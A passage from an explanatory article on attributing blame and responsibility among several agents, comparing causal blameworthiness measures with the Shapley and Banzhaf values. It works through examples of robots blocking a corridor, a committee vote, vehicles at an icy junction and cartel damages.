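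Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves found it disconcerting that each fisherman might get much less blame than the 1/100 that seems intuitive. They suggested that Chockler and Halpern's measures might help to divide the blame. Those measures come closer to that figure here. If every fisherman was certain that all the others would overfish, each one's degree of blame is 1/91, and the total is about 1.1.

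*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where something forbidden has happened but no individual counts as responsible for it. One established remedy is to hold the group responsible, but this doesn't settle each member's share, which matters if the members have to pay for the damage separately.

### What the group could have done

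Friedenberg and Halpern first measure how blameworthy a group is, then divide the result among its members. For the first step, they adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which compares two acts by one agent. Their version compares the chance of harm as things stood with the chance if the group had coordinated in some way, and its cost term also includes the cost of coordinating.

If the fishermen had no common language, coordination might have been so difficult that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0, but if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it is close to 1. A full model would have to describe how they could lobby politicians, install sensors or persuade each other. Friedenberg and Halpern instead assign a cost directly to each set of probabilities that coordination could bring about. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but somebody has to estimate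 the cost of negotiations that never took place.

The second step uses the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its agents. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to the group's blameworthiness when the agents join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. This is the only division that meets three conditions Friedenberg and Halpern consider reasonable, one of which is that the shares add up to the group's total.

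Suppose each of the three robots was certain that the other two would park, and that driving on would have cost nothing. A's individual blameworthiness is 1, while B's and C's are 0, even though B and C could have kept the corridor open together. Now suppose coordinating would have cost B and C 5 units, with N = 10. The pair's blameworthiness is 5/10 = 0.5, and that of any group that includes A is 1, because A could have cleared the corridor alone. Of the six orders in which the robots can join the group, A adds 1 in the four where it joins first or second and 0.5 in the two where it joins last, so its share is 5/6. B adds 0.5 only in the order C, B, A, so its share is 1/12, and by symmetry so is C's. Applied to the 12 units, these shares are 10, 1 and 1. If B and C could have coordinated at no cost, the shares would be 8, 2 and 2.

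### A committee that rejects a bill

Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that it would be better for the bill to pass, but members may benefit from voting no, perhaps because their constituents dislike it. Five vote no, and the bill fails.

The first member, who voted no, believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could pressure the committee at a cost of 100n, raising each member's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

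Given these beliefs, the bill had a 54% chance of passing. Pressure from all seven members would have raised that chance to 99.8%, at a cost of 700. The published results fit N = 5,000, which gives the group a blameworthiness of about 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. The first member's share is 0.073.

The second member had the same beliefs, except that changing her own vote would have cost only 500. The group's blameworthiness is still 0.390, because its best plan doesn't involve changing her vote, but her share is higher, at 0.120. The difference comes from the smaller groups in the Shapley calculation. One person's pressure achieves little, so a member acting alone can best help the bill by changing her own vote. With N = 5,000, the first member acting alone therefore has a blameworthiness of about 0.20, and the second about 0.30.

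| Member | What differs from the first member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | Pressure raises the chances by only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fifth | The others start with a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Sixth | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The third member thinks the group had less power to change the outcome. This lowers the group's blameworthiness but slightly raises her own share, because her vote matters more when pressure on the others is weak. The sixth member voted for the bill but still gets a share of 0.022, because she could have pressed the others to vote for it too.

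Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so the values in the last column aren't shares of a single total. The Shapley value guarantees that the shares add up only when we calculate all of them from the same beliefs and costs. To divide damages, a court would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that this set could come from society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe.

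Some philosophers would reject the division altogether. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper (1968), who compares group responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. The robots' case differs somewhat, because we can say exactly which combinations block the corridor. But that doesn't prove a fair division exists, and Friedenberg and Halpern assume one when they require the shares to add up.

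### Causal models and the Shapley value together

The committee example combines the two approaches, using a causal model to work out what each group could have changed and the Shapley value to divide the result. Friedenberg and Halpern note that these steps are separable, so someone who prefers another measure of group blameworthiness can still divide it with the Shapley value. Chockler and Halpern's 2004 paper mentions that Halpern was already working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition of responsibility based on the Shapley value. They hoped this definition would distinguish the winning voter in the 1–0 election from those in the 100–99 election.

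*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats both the degree of blame and blameworthiness as averages over the causal situations that might be the real one. It describes Friedenberg and Halpern's second step as a causal use of the averaging in SHAP, which divides a predictive model's output among its inputs.

Mu and Najib also combine a causal test with the Shapley value, but they leave out the agents' beliefs. A crash is certain when neither of their two vehicles brakes at the snowy junction, but has a probability of 0.12 when both brake. They divide the 0.88 difference into 0.64 for the vehicle that probably could have stopped and 0.24 for the one that probably couldn't. These shares depend on what the vehicles could do, so a vehicle with no way of knowing about the snow would get the same share as one that had been warned.

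### Responsibility without making a difference

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, instead closes the gap by changing what an individual has to do to avoid responsibility. Beckers holds an agent responsible only if its act caused the outcome and it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

The causal condition first requires that an act be a necessary element of a set of acts sufficient for the outcome. If A and B park, they block the corridor whatever C does, but A alone wouldn't block it, so B's parking is a cause. C's parking is a cause by the same reasoning. Beckers also requires that at least one alternative act would not have caused the outcome in the same way. This excludes some absurd results. Without this requirement, if one assassin holds fire and another's bullet kills the victim, holding fire can count as a cause of the death,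 because an earlier shot would have made the victim fall out of the second bullet's path.

Beckers also rejects some results of Halpern's 2015 definition. Suppose one person loads a gun for a second, who decides not to shoot, and a third then shoots the victim only because the second didn't. Under the 2015 definition, loading the unused gun is part of a cause of the death. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders the members to join in a murder, and they all shoot at once, though any one bullet would have killed the victim. The 2015 definition counts only the leader as a cause, because the others' shots depended on the order. Beckers's test counts the members too. If a dispatcher's order had sent the robots into the corridor, the choice of definition could likewise determine whether B and C were causes at all.

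An agent meets the belief condition if it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it. The second part is for cases like another firing squad, in which all ten rifles contain live bullets and each marksman is certain that the others will shoot. No marksman could have changed the prisoner's chance of survival, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives each a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. Under the second part of the condition, each marksman is responsible because he could have avoided being a cause by not shooting.

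Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a blameworthiness of 0 in a similar case, where someone votes for a candidate whom the army is certain to install anyway. They find it reasonable not to blame the voter for the result, but add that nobody could really be certain the army would succeed. Even so, a small doubt adds only a small amount of blameworthiness, as in the fishermen example.

The order of the two parts matters, because avoiding being a cause can make things worse. In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. Flipping a second switch would make the explosion certain, but because of the wiring, it would lower the assassin's chance of being one of the causes from 60% to 40%. An agent that cared only about not being a cause would flip the switch.

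For a graded version, Beckers compares the act with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely. If several do so equally, the comparison uses the one least likely to make the agent a cause. The degree of responsibility is then

d = (fall in the chance of the outcome) + α · (fall in the chance of being a cause)

where the second term counts as 0 if it is negative, and α sets its importance. An agent that fails either of the main conditions has a degree of 0. If the three robots were each certain that the others would park, A's degree is 1 + α, and B's and C's are α each. How much B and C owe therefore depends entirely on a number that Beckers leaves open. With the fishermen, setting α to 1/100 would give each the intuitive 1/100, but it would be far too low for the robots.

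Beckers's measure fits some evidence about how people judge responsibility. Suppose one assassin is reliable and another almost always loses their nerve, but this time both shoot, and either bullet would have been enough. The reliable assassin expected to make the difference, so their degree of responsibility is higher. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) in which people gave more responsibility to the agent who acted typically when either act was enough, and less to that agent when both acts were necessary, as the formula does.

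Beckers's definition of responsibility doesn't include the cost of acting otherwise, because Beckers treats responsibility as something to establish before asking about blame, which would also take costs and harm into account. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) provide a measure of harm that could be used for this, but they warn that adding up expected harm across people can give inappropriate answers. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a new definition of causation, but its verdicts are almost identical to those of the previous one.

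### Holding an AI system to a standard

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on actual causation or the Shapley value tend to blame whoever contributes more. The objection is fair if an agent contributes more because it does more of the work. For example, an AI system that grades nine essays out of ten may be involved in most of the grading errors even if it is more accurate than the human who grades the rest. The objection is less convincing for A, which contributed more to the blockage because it alone could have prevented it.

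Qi and colleagues consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a human. They judge the system as a whole with a version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, but use separate rules for individual errors. If a human working alone would have avoided the error, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the flagging mechanism. If the human would have made the same error, responsibility falls on the human when the AI flagged the case, and on the AI and the designer when it didn't.

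That last rule holds the AI responsible even though flagging the case would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify it by using the beliefs a responsible AI should have had instead of the real probabilities. Such an AI would always allow that a human might be able to help. The rule treats the AI much like the doctor who should have read about the drug's side effects, but it would assign responsibility even if reading about them would not have saved the patient.

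## The Shapley value as a division of the whole harm

Charging the robots by their degrees of responsibility would raise 24 units for 12 units of harm. Shares set by the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always add up to exactly the total. It is also the only formula that meets certain short lists of conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern relied on one such list when they divided a group's blameworthiness among its members.

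### Averaging over every order

Suppose all three robots start out driving on, then switch one at a time to what they actually did, which was to park. We charge each robot for the harm that its switch adds. The charges depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all six orders:

| Order of switching | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
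| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

These orders are only a device for the calculation and have nothing to do with which robot really parked first.

The same calculation can go through coalitions instead of orders. With n agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

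where S runs over every coalition that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of agents in it. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S, which is the harm added when i joins. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i. B adds harm only when it joins A alone, which happens in one order out of six, so its share is 1/6 × 12 = 2.

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, prefer this average to the degree of responsibility because it includes every group in which an agent makes a difference, not only the smallest.

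### Why this formula

Shapley showed that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total harm.
- Symmetry: two agents get equal shares if each would add the same harm to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: an agent that never adds harm to any coalition pays nothing.
- Additivity: dividing two harms separately and adding up each agent's shares gives the same result as dividing the combined harm.

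Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, explain why a court might want these properties when several firms have fixed prices together. The null-player condition protects a firm wrongly included in a regional market where it played no part. Additivity means a firm owes the same total whether its customers' claims are handled one by one or all at once.

We can see why the conditions leave only one answer by splitting the corridor's harm into simpler pieces. Count 12 units whenever A and B both park, and another 12 whenever A and C both park. If all three park, this gives 24, so we add a correction of −12 for that case. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition settle how to divide each piece, because each one depends equally on the robots it involves and not at all on the others:

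| Piece | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units if A and B park | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 units if A and C park | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| −12 units if A, B and C park | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Additivity then lets us add up the columns. Any table of coalition worths splits into pieces like these, so the argument works for every harm.

The uniqueness of the Shapley value depends heavily on additivity, which is less obviously a matter of fairness than the other three conditions. Mu and Najib cite several attempts to relax it. The best-known alternative comes from Young (1985), who replaced both additivity and the null-player condition with strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if an agent's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies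 efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

Under the Shapley value, an agent's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. Suppose C also blocks a doorway, which causes a separate harm of 12 units. An equal split of the total would raise B's share from 4 to 8, even though B adds as much harm to every coalition as before. The Shapley value leaves B's share at 2 and assigns all the harm from the blocked doorway to C, so the shares of A, B and C become 8, 2 and 14.

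*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that strong monotonicity also removes a reason to underperform when agents divide a benefit. For harms, it means a robot can't reduce its share by adding more harm to every coalition.

A set of conditions may single out one formula across all cases but not within a narrower class. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's conditions are not enough to single out his value if we consider only cases in which every extra agent increases the total. No agent is a null player in such cases, so the null-player condition rules nothing out. Pintér gives a new proof of Young's theorem and shows that the theorem holds within several well-known classes.

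### What the other agents are assumed to do

Both theorems take the table of coalition worths as given. If the table describes the wrong alternatives, the Shapley value still meets every condition but divides the wrong numbers.

Many researchers instead fill in the table by asking which groups could have prevented the harm. A could have prevented it alone, and so could B and C together. Averaging each robot's contribution to prevention again gives 8, 2 and 2, because a robot adds as much to prevention in one order as it adds to the harm in the reverse order.

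But "could have prevented" depends on what we assume about everyone's behaviour. Suppose B was strong enough to tow A out of the corridor, and was programmed to park only where C had already parked. Here are three ways to calculate the shares from the same facts:

| Robots that change their behaviour | The other robots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the default action and drive on | keep to their actual acts | 8 | 2 | 2 |
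| do whatever best prevents the harm | keep to their actual acts | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| drive on | respond as their programs dictate | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, A could have opened the corridor by leaving and B could have opened it by towing A away, but C could not have opened it alone. In the third, C could have opened it by driving on, because then B would not have parked either. B's share is 2, 6 or 0, depending on the assumption, but the shares always total 12. The conditions behind the Shapley value don't determine which row to use.

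Under the second row, B bears responsibility for failing to rescue the situation. This is reasonable if towing other robots is part of B's job, but harsh if B just happens to have a strong motor. Under the third row, B bears no responsibility because it only follows others, which would benefit anyone who builds robots that copy their neighbours. The third row also requires knowing what each robot would have done in situations that never arose. The first row is the easiest to check afterwards because it needs only an agreed default.

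*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* uses the approach in the third row for what it calls causal responsibility. In one of its examples, three people need first aid after a car accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can help one victim. The first bystander helps and the others don't, so at least one victim dies. If the last three would never have responded to each other, any two of them could have saved everyone by helping, and each has a share of 1/3. If the fourth would have helped after seeing the third do so, the third could have saved everyone by helping. The third's share then rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each, although the bystanders' actual behaviour is the same in both cases.

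The paper also defines two other coalition worths. Forward responsibility measures what a group could have guaranteed before anything happened, and strategic responsibility is based on what it could have guaranteed at some point during the actual events, given what its members knew. In the example of the ten marksmen, who don't know which of them has the live bullets, the one who has them gets all the causal responsibility. But only all ten together could have been sure of saving the prisoner, so each has a strategic responsibility of 1/10. The Shapley value can therefore reflect what agents knew, if the coalition worths do. The paper warns against comparing its values across types of responsibility.

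It also gives Suzy and Billy equal shares for the broken bottle, whereas Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model gave Billy nothing. This is because only agents count as players, and the fact that Billy's rock missed isn't an agent. The paper defends this with the example of two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim. It argues that we would hold both legally or morally responsible, even if physics determined whose bullet arrived first.

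### Components whose behaviour nobody observed

A log of what happened often doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) describes a train that passes two switches and ends up on an unfinished line. The second switch could have sent it to its destination instead. The first could have sent it towards a third switch, but since the train never went that way, we don't know where the third switch would have sent it.

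Their method keeps the observed part of the run fixed for every switch outside the coalition and makes one of two assumptions about the unobserved parts. The optimistic version assumes that the third switch would have helped prevent the accident. Either the first or the second switch alone could then have prevented it, so the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The pessimistic version assumes that the third switch would also have caused an accident unless it belonged to the coalition. The first switch could then have prevented the accident only together with the third, and the shares become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second switch now corresponds to A in the corridor example, and the other two correspond to B and C.

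Both assumptions about the third switch are untested, so an investigator who can test the switch should do that instead. The optimistic version is also, in effect, only a yes-or-no test. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) notes that it gives the same positive share to every component with any responsibility and zero to the rest. The paper concentrates on the pessimistic version for this reason.

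The 2025 paper extends both versions to other kinds of failure. The earlier work dealt with systems that must never reach a bad state, such as a train on a closed track. The new definitions also cover systems that fail to reach a required state or fail to keep returning to one.

Baier and colleagues also point out there that the share of a group of components isn't generally the sum of its members' shares. Suppose the same company operates robots B and C in the corridor. If we treat the company as a single agent, neither it nor A could have blocked the corridor alone, so each gets 6 units. If we treat B and C separately, their shares add up to only 4, and A's share rises to 8.

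### Two vehicles at an icy junction

Mu and Najib use the assumption in the second row of the table for their two vehicles at the snowy junction, neither of which brakes. If they had braked, vehicle 1 would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and vehicle 2 a 0.6 chance. They crash only if neither stops, so the coalition worths are:

| Vehicles that keep to not braking | Vehicles that brake | Chance of a crash |
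|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| none | 1 and 2 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

There are only two orders, so each vehicle's share is the average of two marginal contributions:

Vehicle 1: ½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Vehicle 2: ½ · (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value, because the other 0.12 was unavoidable. In general, the Shapley value divides the difference in worth between the full coalition and the empty one. Definitions often set the empty coalition's worth to 0. As *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes, this doesn't change the shares, because subtracting the same number from every coalition's worth leaves each marginal contribution unchanged. If the crash cost $10,000, the two shares would cover $8,800, and the parties would need another rule for the remaining $1,200.

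Vehicle 1 has the larger share because it was more likely to be able to stop, so better brakes can make a vehicle more responsible for the same behaviour. If vehicle 2 had been certain to stop when it braked, the four worths would have been 1, 0, 0.2 and 0, and the shares would have been 0.4 for vehicle 1 and 0.6 for vehicle 2. An owner who had bought better brakes for vehicle 2 would therefore owe more after an identical crash in which neither vehicle braked.

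Mu and Najib also ask how agents would behave if they cared about their shares. They give each agent the utility

utility = expected reward − λ · share of responsibility

where λ sets how much responsibility matters compared with rewards such as a shorter journey. Since each vehicle's share depends on what the other does, the paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies such that no agent could do better by changing only its own.

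To find an equilibrium, the method treats the probability of each action in each state as an unknown. It expresses the agents' rewards and responsibility in terms of these unknowns, then solves for values at which no agent can gain by deviating. If an agent randomises between two actions, both must give it the same utility, because otherwise it would always choose the better one. Many of the equations come from this requirement. The agents' choices may depend only on the current state. Mu and Najib show that when the outcome consists of reaching or avoiding certain states, the memory needed to compute an equilibrium grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time needed may grow much faster.

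Suppose braking lowers each vehicle's reward by 1 unit, λ is 10, and we ignore what a crash would do to the vehicles' own rewards. A vehicle that brakes has no responsibility, since it has done the best it could. If vehicle 1 doesn't brake, its share is 0.64 when vehicle 2 doesn't brake either and 0.48 when vehicle 2 does. Its penalty for not braking is therefore at least 4.8, so it brakes. When vehicle 1 brakes, vehicle 2's share for not braking is only 0.08. The resulting penalty of 0.8 is less than the 1 unit it would lose by braking, so it doesn't brake. In equilibrium, only vehicle 1 brakes and the chance of a crash is 0.2. If λ were above 12.5, both would brake and the chance would fall to the unavoidable 0.12.

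The paper's numerical equilibrium is less reliable because it uses coalition worths that don't match the paper's definition. Those worths imply no risk of a crash when neither vehicle brakes.

### Compensation for a fixed loss

Courts regularly have to divide the whole of a loss among several wrongdoers who caused it, and the Shapley value gives a way to do so. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two campers who carelessly let their fires escape. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the but-for test would excuse both campers. The Shapley value assigns each camper half the loss, because it averages over the two possible orders of the fires, and each fire causes the whole loss when it comes first and none when it comes second.

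In another of their cases, three people lean on a parked car at the same moment and wreck it. If any two of them would have been enough, no one person was necessary or sufficient, but by symmetry each owes a third of the damage. Ferey and Dehez emphasise that someone who was not a necessary cause may still have contributed to the harm.

They propose using the Shapley value as a benchmark after the victim has been paid. This avoids the conflict with tort law that Chockler and Halpern noticed, because Suzy is still liable to the bottle's owner for the full $100. The Shapley value determines only how much she can later claim back from Billy, which is $50 if their rocks hit at the same moment.

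The divisions so far ignore how badly each person behaved. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) show that for harms that follow one another, this two-step process corresponds to a weighted Shapley value. This value divides each piece of a harm among the agents it involves in proportion to weights that a court could base on fault, instead of equally.

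Weights need more care when the harm is overdetermined. Suppose we give C twice the weight of A and B because it ignored a warning. The three pieces of the corridor's harm then divide as follows:

| Piece | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units if A and B park | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 units if A and C park | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| −12 units if A, B and C park | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 2 |

C pays less than B, although C was more at fault. Its extra weight increases its share of both the harm and the negative correction. A court that wanted C to pay more would have to adjust the shares another way.

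European competition law comes close to requiring a formula like Shapley's. Customers of a price-fixing cartel can sue any member for their entire loss, and that firm can then recover contributions from the others. A 2014 EU directive requires these contributions to reflect the firms' "relative responsibility for the harm", but leaves the meaning of that phrase to national law. Napel and Welter argue that the Shapley value is the best measure of it.

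In Napel and Welter's example, three firms make similar products, and those of firms 1 and 2 are especially close substitutes. A customer who bought 10 units from firm 1 paid about 37.5 too much for each, or 375 in total. To divide the 375, they use a model of the market to estimate what the overcharge would have been if only some of the firms had colluded. They assume that firms outside the cartel would have competed for their own profit, as in the third row of the earlier table, rather than tried to keep the customer's price down.

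| Firms in the cartel | Overcharge per unit of firm 1's product |
|---|---|
| none, or only one | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 28.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.73 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 37.49 |

The Shapley value assigns the firms 46.0%, 44.7% and 9.3% of the bill, or about 172, 168 and 35. If the firms instead paid in proportion to the quantities they sold, firm 3 would owe 47%, although its participation had little effect on the price of firm 1's product. Shares based on profits would have a similar problem, because a firm can benefit from a harm without causing it. A firm outside the cartel might even profit most from the higher prices, despite doing nothing wrong.

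The percentages are only as accurate as the market model, since nobody observed a cartel of just firms 1 and 2. Napel and Welter also leave open whether a court should count partial cartels that would have been unstable. But any serious estimate of each firm's contribution would have to consider partial cartels, and using the Shapley value at least makes the assumptions explicit.

Rules for dividing damages also affect how people behave before any harm occurs. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that the but-for test can lead to an inefficient equilibrium, while the Shapley value gives optimal incentives when the injurers act simultaneously. A training penalty doesn't have to compensate anyone, however, and requiring the shares to add up to the whole harm can conflict with giving each agent the right incentive.

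## Banzhaf, other semivalues and the difference penalty

There is less reason to insist on efficiency when nobody has to pay for a harm. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out which formulas satisfy the Shapley value's other defining properties. They considered efficiency natural for a fair division, but not for describing what a player can expect from a given role in a game. For example, two voters' chances of casting the deciding vote don't have to add up to a fixed total.

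*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) adds that efficiency may be inappropriate when a result comes from interactions that nobody can attribute to individuals. No robot in the corridor causes harm alone, so all 12 units come from such interactions. But *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) points out that formulas without efficiency are of limited use for sharing costs fairly.

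### Semivalues

Dubey and colleagues define a semivalue by four conditions:

- Linearity: additivity holds, and doubling a harm doubles every share.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents changes nothing except the names.
- Monotonicity: if extra participation never reduces the harm, no share is negative.
- Projection: if every agent adds a fixed amount of harm whatever the others do, each agent's share is that amount.

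They prove that every formula meeting these conditions is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition:

share of i = Σ p(|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over the coalitions that don't include i. Coalitions of the same size get the same weight because of symmetry, and no weight is negative because of monotonicity. If a harm happens as soon as three agents act, for example, an agent makes a difference to it only by joining two others. A negative weight for coalitions of two would then give the agent a negative share, although the agent can only make things worse. Projection requires the weights of all the coalitions to add up to 1.

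The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the difference penalty are all semivalues. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who proposed it for voting in 1965, gives every coalition the same weight, which is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ with n agents. The difference penalty puts all the weight on the coalition of everyone else. For the three robots, the calculation is:

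| Robots already in the coalition | A adds on average | B or C adds on average | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Difference penalty's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| one | 12 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| two | 12 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value is therefore 12 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/4 = 9 for A and 6 × 1/2 = 3 each for B and C, or 15 in total. The difference penalty is 12 for A and 0 for B and C. These penalties happen to add up to the actual harm here, but they would total 24 if only A and B had parked. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose shares always add up to the harm.

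### One scale for all of them

Dubey and colleagues also show that we can describe every semivalue by a single probability, or by a distribution over such probabilities. Imagine that each of the other agents joins the coalition independently with probability t, and calculate how much harm agent i would then add on average. In the corridor, A adds 12 units unless both B and C are missing, while B adds 12 only if A is there and C isn't:

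A: 12 · [1 − (1 − t)²]

B: 12 · t · (1 − t)

C's formula is the same as B's. Setting t to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and setting it to 1 gives the difference penalty. For the Shapley value, t is random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Measure | t | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm each robot would cause alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
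| Difference penalty | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley value | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

We can read t as a robot's belief about how likely each of the others is to park. If a robot loses nothing by driving on, 12 times its blameworthiness equals its Banzhaf value when it gives each of the others an even chance of parking, and its difference penalty when it is certain that they will park. An even chance may be a sensible guess for a robot that knows nothing about the others, but it is an odd assumption for an investigator who knows that all three parked.

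This assumption matters more in larger groups. With 101 agents, the Banzhaf value gives about 96% of its weight to coalitions of 40 to 60 others, compared with 21% under the Shapley value. Each of the 100 fishermen has a Banzhaf value of almost 0, because coalitions of nine others get hardly any weight, while the Shapley value gives each of them 1/100 of the harm.

The distribution of t has to be the same for any number of agents. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) explains that otherwise a formula could use the Shapley value for an odd number of agents and the Banzhaf value for an even number, and still meet the conditions for each number separately. Adding a fourth robot, parked in another building, would then raise A's share from 8 to 9. The original definition rules this out because it covers groups of every size at once,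 so removing an agent that never adds harm doesn't change anyone else's share.

### How far the total can drift

The scale also shows how far a semivalue's shares can exceed the harm in total. If extra participation never reduces the harm and t has a probability density, a result of Dubey and colleagues implies that the shares add up to at most the harm times the density's highest value. For the Shapley value, the density is 1 everywhere, so the total never exceeds the harm.

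The Banzhaf value and the difference penalty each put all their weight on a single value of t, so their totals across agents have no fixed limit. If a harm happens when at least 51 of 101 agents act, the Banzhaf values add up to about eight times the harm. If the harm happens only when all 101 act, the difference penalties add up to 101 times the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that the Banzhaf value assigned too much blame in one of their simulations.

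An obvious remedy is to scale the shares so that they add up to the harm. Scaling the Banzhaf values from a total of 15 to 12 gives 7.2 for A and 2.4 each for B and C. But as *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) notes, rescaling loses additivity. Suppose C again blocks a doorway, causing another 12 units of harm. If we divide the two harms separately, A's share is still 7.2. If we divide them together, the Banzhaf values for A, B and C are 9, 3 and 15. Scaling their total from 27 to 24 raises A's share to 8, although A had nothing to do with the doorway.

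### Merging two agents

Instead of efficiency, the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, a condition Lehrer introduced in 1988. Under 2-efficiency, if two agents merge into one, so that each is in a coalition whenever the other is, the merged agent's share must equal the sum of their separate shares. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) describes this kind of merger.

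Casajus proves that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both 2-efficiency and the dummy player condition. Under the dummy player condition, an agent that adds the same amount to every coalition is assigned that amount. Earlier proofs also assumed symmetry, but Casajus shows that 2-efficiency already implies it.

For the robots, we can find the Banzhaf values just by merging pairs:

- If A and B merge, the pair can block the corridor without C, and C never adds anything. The pair's share is 12 and C's is 0, so A + B = 12.
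- If A and C merge, the same reasoning gives A + C = 12.
- If B and C merge, A and the pair each need the other. With only two agents, the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree, and both give 6 to each side. So B + C = 6.

The only numbers that fit all three equations are 9, 3 and 3.

This means a company running both B and C would be held responsible for 6 units whether an investigator treated them as one agent or two. Under the Shapley value, it would be held responsible for only 4 if they were treated as two agents, so it would prefer to register them separately. In other cases, a company would prefer to merge its agents. If any one of three robots could have blocked the corridor alone, each has a Shapley value of 4, and merging two of them reduces their combined share from 8 to 6. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) discusses similar incentives for people sharing credit, who may form or break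 up a group just to change their share.

The protection from 2-efficiency is limited, though. Merging B and C leaves their combined share at 6 but reduces A's from 9 to 6, even though A did nothing differently. The protection also covers only two agents merging at a time. A company running all three robots would be assigned 15 units if they counted separately and 12 if they counted as one. Sempere's claim that the Banzhaf value removes the incentive to form groups when outcomes are yes or no is true only for pairs.

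The difference penalty isn't 2-efficient. B and C together could have cleared the corridor, so it would charge them 12 if they were one agent, but it charges them nothing as two separate agents.

### Subtracting what the agent can't change

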